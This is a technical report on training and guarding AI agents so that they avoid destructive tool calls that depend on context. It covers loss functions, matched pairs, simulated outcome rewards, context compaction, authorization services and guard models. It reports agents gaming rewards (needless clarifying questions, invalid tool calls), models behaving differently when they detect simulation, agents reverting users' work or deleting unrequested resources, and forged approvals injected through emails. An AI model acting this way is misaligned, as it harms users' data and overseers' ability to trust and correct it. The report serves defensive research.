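This is the unlikelihood loss with the set of unwanted tokens recomputed from the state each time. It is combined with the ordinary loss, which raises the probability of the correct next token.

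After 10% of training, the penalty had improved the score by 3.6 to 11.0 points on a scale of 0 to 100, depending on the amount of training data. This advantage later shrank. With 600 training examples, the ordinary loss alone cut the probability of rejected tokens from about 14% to below 2% within the first sixth of training. By the end, the penalty had raised the test score by an average of 0.74 points over five runs, with individual results between −4.15 and +5.01.

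Zhang attributes the fading to the unlikelihood loss's weak gradient on tokens that are already rare. The gradient's total magnitude over all logits is 2m, so it disappears as the ordinary loss makes those tokens rarer.

This suggests that correct demonstrations from both kinds of history may teach the office agent much of the distinction without any penalty. However, Zhang's training data included many correct examples in every state, while an agent's logs may contain few examples of the right response after a failed copy. A trainer would have to produce those demonstrations deliberately.

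An automaton would be well suited to enforcing the daily transfer limit. With $900 already sent and a limit of $1,000, it can reject `900` as the first token of the amount. It has to accept `100`, which reaches the limit exactly, and then reject a following `0`, which would make the amount 1000. No fixed list of tokens could do this. But the automaton uses only what is recorded in its state, so if the owner raises the limit in a message, it would keep enforcing the old limit unless something converts that message into a new number.

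Zhang also tried removing the rejected tokens from the calculation instead of penalizing them. That model scored 76.80 on the development data when a filter blocked the same tokens during use, but only 3.23 without the filter. An agent trained behind a filter that silently removes dangerous calls could similarly depend on that filter.

### A prohibition that changes with the prompt

In *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots to avoid a topic only when the system prompt forbids it. For example, a chatbot for applicants to British universities should not discuss American ones. Before this training, the 13-billion-parameter model brought up the topic in 34% of test conversations whether or not the prompt forbade it.

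The training set contained 162,000 conversations built from about 2,500 pairs of competing subjects, such as Nike and Adidas. In each conversation, a model wrote a reply that mentioned the forbidden subject and then rewrote the reply without it. DPO trained the chatbot to prefer the rewritten version when the prompt contained the prohibition. DPO's β setting was fairly high, at 0.5, to keep the chatbot close to its original behaviour.

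After training, the chatbot mentioned the topic in 15% of conversations when the prompt forbade it and 34% when it did not. Discrimination rose from 0 to about 1.1, and a 7-billion-parameter model improved similarly. The improvement did not require a separate term for conversations in which the topic was allowed, perhaps because the forbidden subject kept changing. Checking the prompt helps with all 162,000 conversations, while avoiding a single subject everywhere, such as Adidas, helps with very few. A trainer could likewise vary the folders, recipients and amounts across matched pairs of safe and unsafe contexts.

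But the test can't rule out that the chatbot learned to avoid the training subjects in every context. The test used only new subjects, which training had never penalized the chatbot for mentioning. The unchanged 34% shows that the rule transferred without making the chatbot avoid topics in general. The test would have needed to include training subjects to show whether the chatbot still talked about Adidas when allowed. The strong results for written rules in SameFact also suggest that an explicit prohibition is an easy kind of deciding fact.

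### Agents trained on contrasting states

Lu and colleagues come closest to paired training for tool calls. They edited recorded tasks to change the correct next step. In the edited versions, a value was missing, the agent had to look a value up, no suitable tool existed, or the task was already finished. Of about 30,000 training examples, 55% had a counterpart that required a different action.

Besides rewarding completed tasks, the method scores each token the agent writes. A frozen copy of the original model computes the token's log-probability after the current history and again after the paired one. The difference, limited to between −1 and 1, becomes the token's weight in training. Tokens that fit both histories equally well get a weight near zero, so the method needs no hand-made mask to pick out the tokens that matter. While scoring, the frozen model is also given a description of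 the right course of action for each history. The agent never gets this description.

Qwen3-8B acted correctly after both histories in 76.9% of pairs with a missing value, up from 63.5%, and in 85.8% of pairs that called for a lookup, up from 73.2%. It still chose the right tool about 97% of the time when it should act, so it didn't become generally reluctant to act.

The contrast between histories accounts for only part of this. On the lookup pairs, which came from the pool of training data, rewarding completed tasks on the same edited data already brought the figure to 80.2%. On the missing-value pairs, which came from recordings kept out of training, another tool-use model reached 75.4% without this method. None of the edited facts concerned safety or permission.

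In *SafeBranch*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained agents to do household tasks safely in a simulator. When an agent did something dangerous, they returned the simulator to the step that caused it and had the agent try again with advice from a second model. They then removed the advice and trained the agent to prefer the safe action over the dangerous one, given the same history.

The original agent safely completed 1 of 32 test tasks. The trained agent safely completed 9, compared with 7 for one that imitated the safe actions and 0 for one trained with DPO on whole runs. These numbers are small, and Lee and colleagues used the same 32 tasks to choose which version of each agent to report. On 138 tasks with unfamiliar objects, safe completions rose from 4.8% to 46.9%, compared with 43.4% for imitation. But the share of those tasks completed, safely or not, fell from 80.3% to 69.4%.

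This method trains the agent only on histories that contain a real danger, without matched safe ones, so the agent never practises taking a risky-looking action when it is safe. Excessive caution could explain the fall in completed tasks, though the data don't establish the cause.

Adding a separate set of helpful examples may not fix such a problem. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, trained agents with DPO for safety, helpfulness or both. Across all setups, safer agents were less helpful, and a linear fit explained 77% of the variation. Agents trained for both goals fell on the same line, even though the data contained answers that were both safe and helpful. In this report's terms, the training seems to have changed the caution level without improving discrimination. The effects of safety training also largely survived later training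 for helpfulness. If context-free avoidance is equally durable, later training may not remove it, so the safe half of each pair should be in the same training run as the penalty.

### Wrong labels

If a share e of the pairs have their labels swapped at random, nothing in the data marks the wrong ones, so the model learns the average. With a term that raises the safe call, the loss after a failed copy is lowest when the probability of deletion equals e. Labels that are 94% accurate, as the guard model described earlier was on one agent's runs, would therefore train the agent to delete the folder after 6% of failed copies. With a KL term instead, at equal weight, the deletion rate settles lower, at e times the original model's rate, or 3% if that model deleted the folder half the time.

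Systematic errors are worse, because if the labeller always overlooks permissions that the owner has withdrawn, the agent will learn to overlook them too. High average accuracy can hide such errors. Lu and colleagues compared a model's labels for what agents had recognized in their reasoning with the majority of three Claude Opus judgments. Agreement was 97.2% when weighted to the natural mix of cases, but 70.4% in a sample with extra rare cases.

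The held-out test labels should come from a different source than the training labels. For the deletion, a program can compare every file in the archive with the original, and two people can read the owner's messages. If the agent agrees more with the training labels than with the test labels, the training labels are at fault. Results should be reported separately for each kind of deciding fact, since a systematic error would show up in that breakdown.

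### Giveaway phrases

A model that writes the unsafe histories may begin every failed report with "Unfortunately", and the agent can then lower its loss by detecting that word. In the toy model, training moves the weights along the difference between the two feature vectors, so each feature contributes to the learned gap in proportion to the square of its difference. Suppose the word separates the histories three times as strongly as the deciding fact. The word then accounts for 9 / (9 + 1), or 90%, of the learned gap, and a discrimination of 8 on the training pairs would shrink to 0.8 on pairs without the word. The word also makes the histories easier to tell apart, so unusually fast learning is a warning sign.

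Careful editing reduces the problem. When Lu and colleagues removed a value from a user's message, their instructions required the result to read as if the user had forgotten to mention it, with no placeholder or remark that something was missing. Lee and colleagues removed their adviser's comments and discarded pairs in which the safe action relied on facts from those comments. Making half of the pairs by editing safe histories and half by editing unsafe ones also helps, because traces of editing then don't line up with the label.

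Before training, the trainer can hide the deciding fact in each history and train a simple classifier to guess the label from what remains. On new pairs, the classifier should be right half the time. After training, the test set should include pairs in which the suspected phrase appears with the opposite label, such as a successful copy whose report begins "Unfortunately, this took longer than expected". As another check, Lu and colleagues deleted irrelevant parts of the history, and their agents kept the same type of action in 92.6% to 96.2% of comparisons.

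### A new shortcut

Even well-edited pairs can teach the wrong rule if the deciding fact is always worded the same way. If every authorized payment in the training data follows a message with the word "approved", the agent may learn to pay whenever it sees that word. The test by Hosseini and colleagues has this weakness because every "not" in it made the usual answer wrong. A model that avoided the usual answer after any "not" would do as well as one that interpreted the sentence correctly.

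A test for this shortcut varies the word and the fact separately. In each row below, the agent is about to send 48,000 to the timber supplier.

| Message from the owner | Contains "approved" | Authorizes the payment |
|---|---|---|
| "I've approved the timber invoice for 48,000." | Yes | Yes |
| "I've approved the timber invoice for 4,800." | Yes | No |
| "Yes, pay the timber supplier the full 48,000." | No | Yes |
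| "Hold the timber payment until I've seen the invoice." | No | No |

An agent that responds to the word pays in the top two rows, while one that responds to the authorization pays in the first and third. Pairs made only from the top and bottom rows can't distinguish these agents in training or testing. Both the training and test sets therefore need to include the middle rows, with different wording in the test set. Other useful cases are "I haven't approved this yet" and an approval for last year's invoice.

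This shortcut could leave the firm worse off than context-free avoidance would, because an agent that pays whenever someone writes "approved" can empty the account, whereas refusing every large payment is an inconvenience.

### Forged approvals

Supplier emails, invoices and web pages also enter the history as tool results, and any of them can contain a claim that the owner has approved a payment. Paired training could make the agent more likely to act on such claims, because it teaches the agent that an approval turns a forbidden payment into a correct one.

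The remedy is to extend some pairs with further histories, such as one in which the owner writes the approval and another in which the same sentence comes in a supplier's email, making the payment unsafe. Safety then depends on who wrote the approval, which the model can usually identify from the markers around each message. But the agent must not learn to ignore every approval in a tool result, because a firm may keep genuine approvals in an accounting system. The training therefore also needs safe histories in which the agent looks up the invoice in that system and finds it approved.

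For the held-out test, the trainer should place identical approval text in the owner's message, the accounting system, a supplier's email and an attached file, and compare how often the agent pays. The test should also include forgeries of a kind absent from training, such as a quoted "message from the owner" at the bottom of an invoice. If a fraudster has taken over the owner's account, the input may contain no evidence that a message is forged, and then no set of training pairs can teach the model to detect the forgery.

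## Rewarding the resulting state in simulated environments

Localized penalties and matched pairs both require someone to mark a particular call as unsafe. A trainer can avoid this by letting the agent finish its task in a simulated environment and scoring the state it leaves behind. The same command then earns different rewards in different situations because it has different results.

For the office agent, the trainer would build a replica of the firm's file system and make the copying tool fail in some runs. The agent gets the owner's request for more disk space, and when it finishes, a program compares the disk and the archive with the original records. The program might give a reward of 1 if the space is free and every record survives, 0 if the folder is still there, and −9 if records are gone. Deleting `/srv/exports/2025` gets 1 after a good copy and −9 after a failed one, although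 the program never checks the path in the call. An agent that overwrote the records would also get −9, even if no list of dangerous tokens covered that command.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer partly in this way. In one kind of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program. Composer then has to rebuild it, and the program's tests determine the reward. Cursor reports that creating such tasks on a large scale can cause reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to earn the reward without doing the intended work. The office agent could do the same if the check only counted the files in the archive, since 900 empty files would pass.

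### How the reward reaches the dangerous call

Suppose the agent has reached history h and may now make call c. In standard reinforcement learning, the average push on the raw score of that call is

π(c | h) × [Q(h, c) − Q(h)]

where Q(h, c) is the average final reward if the agent makes the call, and Q(h) is the average over everything it might do from h. If the agent deletes the folder half the time and otherwise leaves it alone, the push is +0.25 after a good copy and −2.25 after a failed one. So the reward supplies both halves of a matched pair, provided the simulator produces both kinds of history. It also reaches earlier commands that raised the risk, such as the redefinition of HOME in the deletions described earlier.

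This precision holds only on average, because the penalty for a single failed run also falls on its correct steps. These undeserved penalties cancel out over many runs, but slowly if the runs are long. According to pueding's *Cursor Composer 2.5*, runs of modern coding agents exceed 100,000 tokens, and noise hides the signal about any one decision. A localized penalty avoids this noise, but it depends on someone choosing the right token.

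Cursor's remedy, as pueding describes it, is to insert a short hint at a particular point in the run. A KL loss then moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards its probabilities with the hint. For the office agent, the hint might be a reminder just before the deletion that the copy stopped after 412 files. This sends the training signal to the decision that matters, but someone still has to find that decision and write the hint.

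Outcome rewards also require the agent to make the dangerous call during training, whereas a trainer can apply a localized penalty to a call from old logs or another model. If the agent makes the call once in 1,000 runs, only about 0.8% of groups of eight runs contain it, and the agent learns nothing about the danger from the rest. The trainer can fix this by making the dangerous situation more common. Suppose users edit the agent's files in one task out of 100, and the agent then reverts their edits 30% of the time. Planting a conflicting edit in every run would increase the number of examples from three per 1,000 runs to 300.

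Generating those runs takes most of the compute. At 100,000 tokens per run, producing one example of an error that occurs once in 1,000 runs takes about 100 million tokens, whereas a penalty on a logged error needs only one pass over one run. Willison quotes Cursor as saying that its training requires hundreds of thousands of sandboxed coding environments running at once. However, a company that already trains its agents this way can add a check for lost files to existing runs with little extra compute. For a small firm with a handful of logged accidents, the penalty requires much less compute.

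The simulation also has to be realistic. OpenAI tested this by rerunning real coding sessions with a model that imitated the tools' responses. A judge model that had to identify the original session picked the simulated one 42% of the time, close to the 50% that a perfect imitation would get. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor point out in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that people are harder to imitate than computers. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says that a model can sometimes tell that an environment is fake and behaves differently in it. An agent could therefore learn to protect files only when the user seems simulated, and a test in the same simulator wouldn't reveal this.

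### Conflicting edits from a simulated user

OpenAI noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits a user had made during the run. It therefore had a simulated user make conflicting edits during reinforcement learning, and rewarded the model if it didn't revert them, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) describes the same training for GPT-5.2-Codex.

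When the reward depends on the resulting state, the same command can earn different rewards. Suppose an agent is renaming a function throughout a project. Halfway through, the simulated user changes a discount rule in one of the same files, and a test fails. The agent could run `git reset --hard`, which discards uncommitted changes. This would be a reasonable way to start over if only the agent had edited the files, but now it would also destroy the user's work. The agent can often tell the two cases apart by comparing the changes in the files with the edits in its own history.

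An agent that did nothing would also leave the user's edits intact. OpenAI presumably combined this reward with one for completing the task, but neither document explains how.

The addendum also introduces OpenAI's test of destructive actions. The table below collects scores from the addendum and from OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The last two columns come from a harder test, in which the agent has to undo its own changes after a long run without undoing the user's.

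| Model | Avoids destructive actions | Perfect reversion | User's work preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | – | – |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.3-Codex improved on the first test but got worse on the harder one, where it preserved the user's work in only 8% of cases. The model seems to have learned to leave a user's edits alone during ordinary coding, but not during tasks that called for undoing changes. A general rule against reverting anything wouldn't explain this result, because an agent following that rule would have preserved the user's work almost every time.

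OpenAI then trained its agents on that kind of task, again with simulated user work to protect, and GPT-5.4 did much better. GPT-5.5 improved mostly at completing the reversion. If a perfect reversion requires leaving the user's work intact, as the name suggests, GPT-5.4 completed the reversion in about a third of the runs in which it preserved that work, and GPT-5.5 did so in about nine tenths.

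The reversion test measures whether a model can tell who made a change, but a better score in the simulator didn't ensure better behaviour on that point in real sessions. When OpenAI reran sessions from its own staff's coding work, GPT-5.5 was more likely than GPT-5.4 to treat work that was already there as its own. Nearly all of the misbehaviour in this comparison was of low severity.

### Avoiding damage and finishing the task

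As noted earlier, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.88 and 0.83 on avoiding overwrites, and both scored 0.44 on also completing the task correctly. OpenAI also tested Terra and Luna, the smaller GPT-5.6 models. If each score is a share of runs, the results can be split into three outcomes:

| Model | No overwrite, correct | No overwrite, incorrect | Overwrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 44% | 44% | 12% |
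| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 39% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 37% | 44% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 32% | 41% | 27% |

The combined score alone would make GPT-5.5 and Sol look equally good, although Sol overwrote data in 17% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 12%. Avoidance alone would hide that both models failed more than half of the tasks. Even together, the two scores don't separate runs in which the agent tried and failed from runs in which it gave up, because the middle column includes both. That column would include the runs of an agent that stopped whenever it saw a conflicting edit, so a trainer who wants to detect context-free avoidance should separately count the runs in which the agent gave up.

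The comparison between GPT-5.5 and Sol may also be unfair to Sol. OpenAI says it tested and deployed earlier models with extra prompts to be careful about overwriting. It trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwrites without such prompts while working more independently. OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-5.5 had its prompt in this comparison. If GPT-5.5 did, Sol's lower score could come from not having the prompt rather than from worse training.

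Prompts also make it hard to interpret the rise from 0.76 to 0.88 between GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI describes the two models' training in almost the same words, but it also added a prompt to its command-line program telling GPT-5.3-Codex to clarify conflicting edits with the user before continuing. Some of the improvement could come from that prompt or from other differences between the models.

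Separating these causes would require two copies of one model that differ only in whether they had the simulated-user training, each tested with and without the prompt. OpenAI hasn't published such a comparison. It also doesn't say which loss it used, how it weighed preserving the user's edits against completing the task, or whether agents that reverted edits got a penalty or only missed a reward.

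The number of test cases is missing too. With 100 cases per model, a gap like the one between 0.88 and 0.83 could easily arise by chance, while with 1,000 it would be strong evidence of a real difference. It's also unclear how closely the test resembles the training. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI warns that its prompt injection tests come from the same data as the training, so they don't measure how well a model handles new attacks. OpenAI doesn't say whether this also applies to the tests of destructive actions.

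These scores all concern one kind of deciding fact, which is whether the user or the agent made a change. They don't show whether an agent trained this way would notice a failed backup or an exhausted payment limit. Sol deleted virtual machines that the user hadn't named, which suggests that the training doesn't cover every kind of deciding fact.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a wider range of dangers. In realistic browsing and office tasks, Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorized transactions or data deletions. But OpenAI also changed other things, including the data for Astra's first stage of training and the grading during reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding outcomes. OpenAI also cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

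### How penalties on outcomes teach inaction

Jackson and colleagues describe an agent, Composer, that learned to avoid a penalty by not acting. They trained it on the reactions of real users, not simulated ones, and released new versions as often as every five hours. Part of Composer's reward depended on its edits. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it got no penalty for code it hadn't written.

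Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But the incentive to ask never reversed because of a quirk in the reward, which Jackson and colleagues don't explain. They write that editing rates fall steeply if nobody intervenes. They noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

Composer also learned to avoid negative rewards by making invalid tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. This worked because Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls. Cursor fixed the problem by counting those calls as failures. The same loophole could appear in safety training if the trainer removes crashed or unfinished runs before computing the penalties.

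A short calculation shows how an agent can come to ask too much. Let r be the chance that deleting the folder would destroy records, M the penalty for destroying them, and k the price of a question. Finishing the task safely earns 1, and the owner always answers correctly. Then

deleting at once earns (1 − r) − rM

asking first earns (1 − r) − k

Asking is better whenever the risk r is greater than k / M. If questions carry no penalty (k = 0), the agent does better by asking at any risk above zero, so it may learn to ask before every deletion. With M = 9 and k = 0.09, it does better by asking only when the risk is above 1%.

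The size of the penalty can cause a similar problem even if the agent can't ask. In the toy model from earlier, suppose the copy fails in 10% of runs, the cosine between the two histories is 0.9, and the agent starts by deleting the folder half the time in both cases. A safe deletion earns 1 and leaving the folder alone earns 0. The first training step, with a learning rate of 1, then has these average effects:

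| Reward for destroying records | Change in safe logit | Change in unsafe logit |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | +0.20 | +0.18 |
| −9 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| −50 | −0.90 | −1.05 |

A small penalty makes the agent more likely to delete in both cases, and a large one makes it less likely to. The first step moves both logits in the right direction only when the penalty, weighted by how often copies fail, roughly balances the reward for safe deletions.

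With a penalty of 50, the agent can in principle recover from its early caution, because the reward still favours deleting after good copies. But in this model the rate of safe deletions drops below 1% before rising again. At that point the agent attempts so few deletions that it has little chance to learn that safe ones earn a reward. Real training could easily end before the recovery. Starting with a moderate penalty and raising it once the agent can tell good copies from bad ones should reduce this risk, as should adding recorded examples of correct deletions.

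It seems better for the reward to rank outcomes, with a correct result without damage highest, an unfinished task lower, and damage much lower still. OpenAI's combined measure instead gives 1 for a correct result without damage and 0 for everything else. Used as a reward, it would give an agent nothing for doing nothing, but an agent that couldn't complete a task correctly would have no incentive to avoid destroying files.

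### Testing for needless questions

OpenAI uses Confirmation Consent, its test for needless permission requests, to evaluate a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning and judges whether the agent asked needlessly. The published score is the share of needless requests the monitor catches multiplied by the share of other runs it correctly clears, so it doesn't show how often the agent asks. A monitor that catches 90% of needless requests and clears 80% of other runs would score 0.72 whether the agent asks needlessly in 5% of runs or 50%.

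OpenAI separately estimated how often a model asks for unnecessary confirmation. It took conversations like those in ordinary ChatGPT use, had GPT-5.4 write the final reply, and automatically labelled the replies that asked needlessly. But this covers only a single reply in a chat, so the result may be a poor guide to how an agent behaves halfway through cleaning up a disk.

OpenAI also tests whether models ask for confirmation when they should during computer use. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 for financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes messages and 0.93 for other confirmations. OpenAI doesn't say whether needless questions lower these scores, so an agent might be able to score 1.00 by asking before every action.

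A trainer can measure both missed and unnecessary confirmation requests with matched pairs of tasks in which only the confirmation policy changes. For example, an agent has to pay an approved $900 invoice, and the owner's policy requires confirmation for payments above $500 in one version and above $5,000 in the other. An agent that follows the policy asks in the first version and pays at once in the second, while one that has learned to avoid penalties asks in both. The trainer should also count refusals, broken calls and runs that stop before the task is done, because an agent penalized for asking may give up instead.

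## When the model cannot see the deciding fact

Training can teach an agent to respond to the deciding fact only if that fact reaches the model. The agent samples each token from π(x | h), which depends only on the history h. If a safe situation and an unsafe one produce the same history, every token, and therefore every call, has the same probability in both, so discrimination is zero.

This is true for any weights, whatever loss produced them. A larger model doesn't help. Longer reasoning doesn't help either, because the model writes its reasoning from the same history. It might write that the folder could be a link to live data, but it would write this equally often in both situations. In the toy model, the cosine between the two histories is 1, and no change in the weights can make their logits differ.

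A trainer with complete records could label such cases correctly, but the model would still learn their average, as it does with random labelling errors. If 1% of the cases that share a history are unsafe, training with the unlikelihood loss and an equally weighted term that raises the call's probability when it is safe teaches the agent to delete the folder 99% of the time, whether or not deletion is safe. A heavier penalty lowers that rate equally in safe and unsafe cases.

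### How facts go missing

A path doesn't always show what it leads to. A symbolic link is a file system entry that points to another location, so `/srv/exports/2025` could be an ordinary folder or a link to the live accounts. If the agent has only read a list of names, its history is the same in both cases. But if the path is a link, a deletion tool that follows links would destroy live records.

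Facts can also change after the agent reads them. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) describes an agent that prepares a software release. The owner then revokes the only approval, but the files and the destination stay the same, so a check for changed files passes and the release goes out without permission. Santos-Grueiro also found 17 security advisories for fixed approval flaws in three agent products. In 12, the approval didn't cover what the agent executed, and in five, it still applied after the facts behind it had changed, such as when a script was rewritten. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) calls this kind of flaw "checked once, trusted forever".

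Facts get lost when the program replaces a long history with a summary. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had an agent suggest emails to delete and told it not to act until the user said so. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before the summary. Afterwards, a scripted message that did not authorize deletions told it to continue, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had left out the instruction to wait.

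The instruction survived in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). The sessions came from only 20 random seeds, each with five versions of the final message, so the evidence is weaker than the total suggests. When the user's next message repeated the instruction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. In those 13, the agent had the instruction and ignored it, which training could in principle fix.

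The summarizers that Wang and colleagues tested kept an average of 17% of such instructions across three kinds of task. GPT-5.4-mini kept the most, but its rate ranged from 6.7% to 98% depending on the task. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that summaries of real sessions dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Summarizing earlier barely changed the task scores of models with long inputs, so a test of task completion could miss the loss. Attackers can also exploit this loss, and *Governance Decay* (2026) studies an attack that steers the summary into omitting a legitimate rule.

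The best remedy is to keep the deciding fact in the model's input. Wang and colleagues extracted the user's constraints separately and appended them to the summary, which preserved over 90% of the constraints without changing the agent.

### Acting, refusing or checking

An agent that can't see a fact can often look it up. Suppose deleting the folder has a value of 1 if it is safe and −1,000 if it destroys live records, and 1% of such folders are dangerous to delete. Checking first always reveals the danger but subtracts 0.1 from the total value.

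| Choice | Safe folder (99%) | Dangerous folder (1%) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | 1 | −1,000 | −9.01 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check, then delete only if safe | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.89 |

With these values, checking is the best choice when the risk is between 0.01% and 90%. If the agent can't check, it should refuse once the risk exceeds about 0.1%. A penalty that makes the agent refuse is therefore better than letting it delete at once, but the agent misses the 0.89 it would get by checking.

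The check is worse than refusing if it misses more than 8.9% of dangerous folders, because each percentage point it misses lowers the average value by 0.1.

The check also has to be recent. If the check is perfect but one safe folder in 1,000 becomes dangerous before the deletion runs, deleting after a clean check is worth −0.001 on average. Checking lowers the total to about −0.10, so the agent should refuse. The agent can shorten the time between the check and the deletion by checking immediately before the call, but it can't eliminate it. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes the classic remedy, which is to combine the check and the action in one indivisible step. That step takes place in the software that performs the action.

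### Rewarding the check

A localized penalty on the path can at best teach the agent to refuse. Rewarding the step that reveals the fact would be better, such as running a command that shows where a link points, rechecking the approval or asking the owner. The agent can learn this without knowing which situation it is in, because checking is the right choice in both.

A restricted preference loss that favours the check over the deletion can teach the agent to check first. The result then distinguishes two cases that previously had the same history, so matched pairs can teach the agent to delete after one result and stop after the other. Without those pairs, the agent could learn to run the check and then delete the folder whatever the result.

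The labels should also change, to record whether the agent checked the folder before deleting it. The history doesn't show whether the folder was a link, but it does show whether the agent checked, so the model can learn from this label. An unchecked deletion then counts as an error even when it does no harm.

Current models don't reliably check on their own whether a relevant fact has changed. Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks in which an approval or another relevant fact changed while the agent worked. The prompt stated the authorization rule, but without a notice of the change, all five usually finished the task without valid authorization, even when they had a tool that could have revealed the change. With a timely notice, the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models avoided nearly all unauthorized actions, so they could evidently use the fact but hadn't looked for it. Qwen and Gemma avoided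 fewer.

Outcome rewards in a simulator could teach the same habit if some of the simulated folders are links and some approvals expire. The trainer should apply a small penalty for each check or question, to discourage the unnecessary confirmations described earlier.

### Tools that appear only after authorization

Some facts are easier to check in the program around the model than to teach to the model. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) describes hiding risky tools until the program's record contains the right authorization variables. For example, `transfer_funds` stays hidden until a trusted step, `confirm_payment`, sets `payment_confirmed`. If the variable is missing, the program offers the agent a step that can set it. If no such step exists, the tool stays hidden and the program asks for outside help.

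The program tracks which step set each variable, while the agent may have only a written claim that someone confirmed the payment. A forged approval in a supplier's email therefore can't unlock the tool, as long as email contents can't set the variable.

Iyer and Babu tested this by planting malicious instructions in emails and files. When the program showed tools based on whether the task seemed to need them, 25% of attacks triggered the targeted tool. With the authorization check, none did. The results were identical for seven language models, mostly because of how the test works. An agent can't call a tool it doesn't have, and the 25% corresponds to the 20 of 80 tasks in which Iyer and Babu built a dangerous shortcut. When the attacks could forge the variables, the rate returned to 25%.

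A more basic limitation, which Iyer and Babu acknowledge, is that their method doesn't prevent bad arguments to an authorized tool. Once the payment tool is visible, the agent can write any amount. The method also relies on someone choosing the right variables. In their benchmark, reading a file can set `deletion_approved`, but this seems to show that the agent looked at the file rather than that the owner agreed to lose it. Their formal model also never removes variables, so it can't represent a withdrawn approval.

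### Authorization at the moment of execution

Santos-Grueiro puts the check in the service that carries out the action. The service accepts a change only if a current approval covers the change's exact target, operation and content, so an approval for a payment of 4,800 wouldn't cover one of 48,000. The service verifies this in the same indivisible step as the change, so a revocation takes effect even if the agent read the old approval a second earlier.

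The service also has to check that the facts it relies on come from the same approval. Suppose a document is now at version 8. Its owner approved a change to version 7, later approved one to version 8, and then revoked the later approval. A program that checks each fact separately could find one approval that is still live and another that names the current version, and allow the change even though no live approval covers version 8.

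In coding tasks, a service that checked only whether the files had changed applied all 12 releases whose approval the owner had revoked, while the protected service applied none. In 11 of 12 cases, the agents then published to a separately authorized test site, which their instructions named as a fallback. In another experiment, the owner made the change after the model's last turn, so training the model could not have helped. The protected version refused 28 unauthorized changes in that experiment.

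The check added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took about 50 milliseconds. However, it can't account for a fact missing from the policy or stop an agent that reaches the data by another route. If the approval service goes down, legitimate work may stop too.

### Guard models

A guard model can judge calls that no exact rule covers. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents TS-Guard, which reads the user's request, the history and the proposed call, and rates the call before the program executes it. TS-Guard also judges whether the request is harmful and whether the call follows from an attacker's instructions.

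TS-Guard receives the finished call, which the agent doesn't have while it is still writing the arguments. It has no other facts that the agent lacks, so the argument about identical histories applies to it too. If nothing in the history shows that a path is a link, the guard can't detect that either. A developer could give a guard its own access to the file system, but the missing fact would then come from that access.

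Guards often block safe calls even when they have the facts. Mou and colleagues tested several guards on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which the text an agent reads may contain an attacker's instructions. GPT-4o, used as a guard, caught every unsafe call but, judging by its published accuracy, also blocked about 62% of the safe ones. TS-Guard caught 89% of the unsafe calls and blocked about 7% of the safe ones. At that rate, it would still interrupt an agent about seven times in a task with 100 safe calls.

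What happens after a warning matters as well. The table shows results on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as the agent:

| Setup | Successful attacks | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 56.16% | 26.87% |
| TS-Guard stops the run | 0.95% | 20.79% |
| TS-Guard returns its analysis to the agent | 1.16% | 42.78% |

Returning the analysis to the agent lets it choose a better call, whereas stopping the run also ends the legitimate work. With Qwen2.5-14B as the agent, this feedback cut attacks from 17.59% to 1.79% and left task completion almost unchanged. Mou and colleagues note that agents sometimes fail to use the feedback.

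### When only the form of a call changes

An agent can express the same action as a structured call, a line of Python or a shell command. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *TOOLROSETTA*, tested whether the format changes a guard's verdict. They used a program to rewrite each proposed call as Python and as a shell command, then convert it back to confirm that the tool and arguments were the same. The request, the history and the correct label didn't change. To measure random variation, they also made trivial changes such as adding a space.

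They tested 11 guards. The table shows how often some of them blocked safe calls among 1,220 steps from AgentDojo:

| Guard | Safe calls blocked, original form | Change in shell form (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 16% | +47.1 |
| AgentDoG | 63% | +29.8 |
| ShieldAgent | 40% | +26.8 |
| TS-Guard | 8% | +21.2 |
| StepGuard | 4% | +0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | +2.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0.0 |

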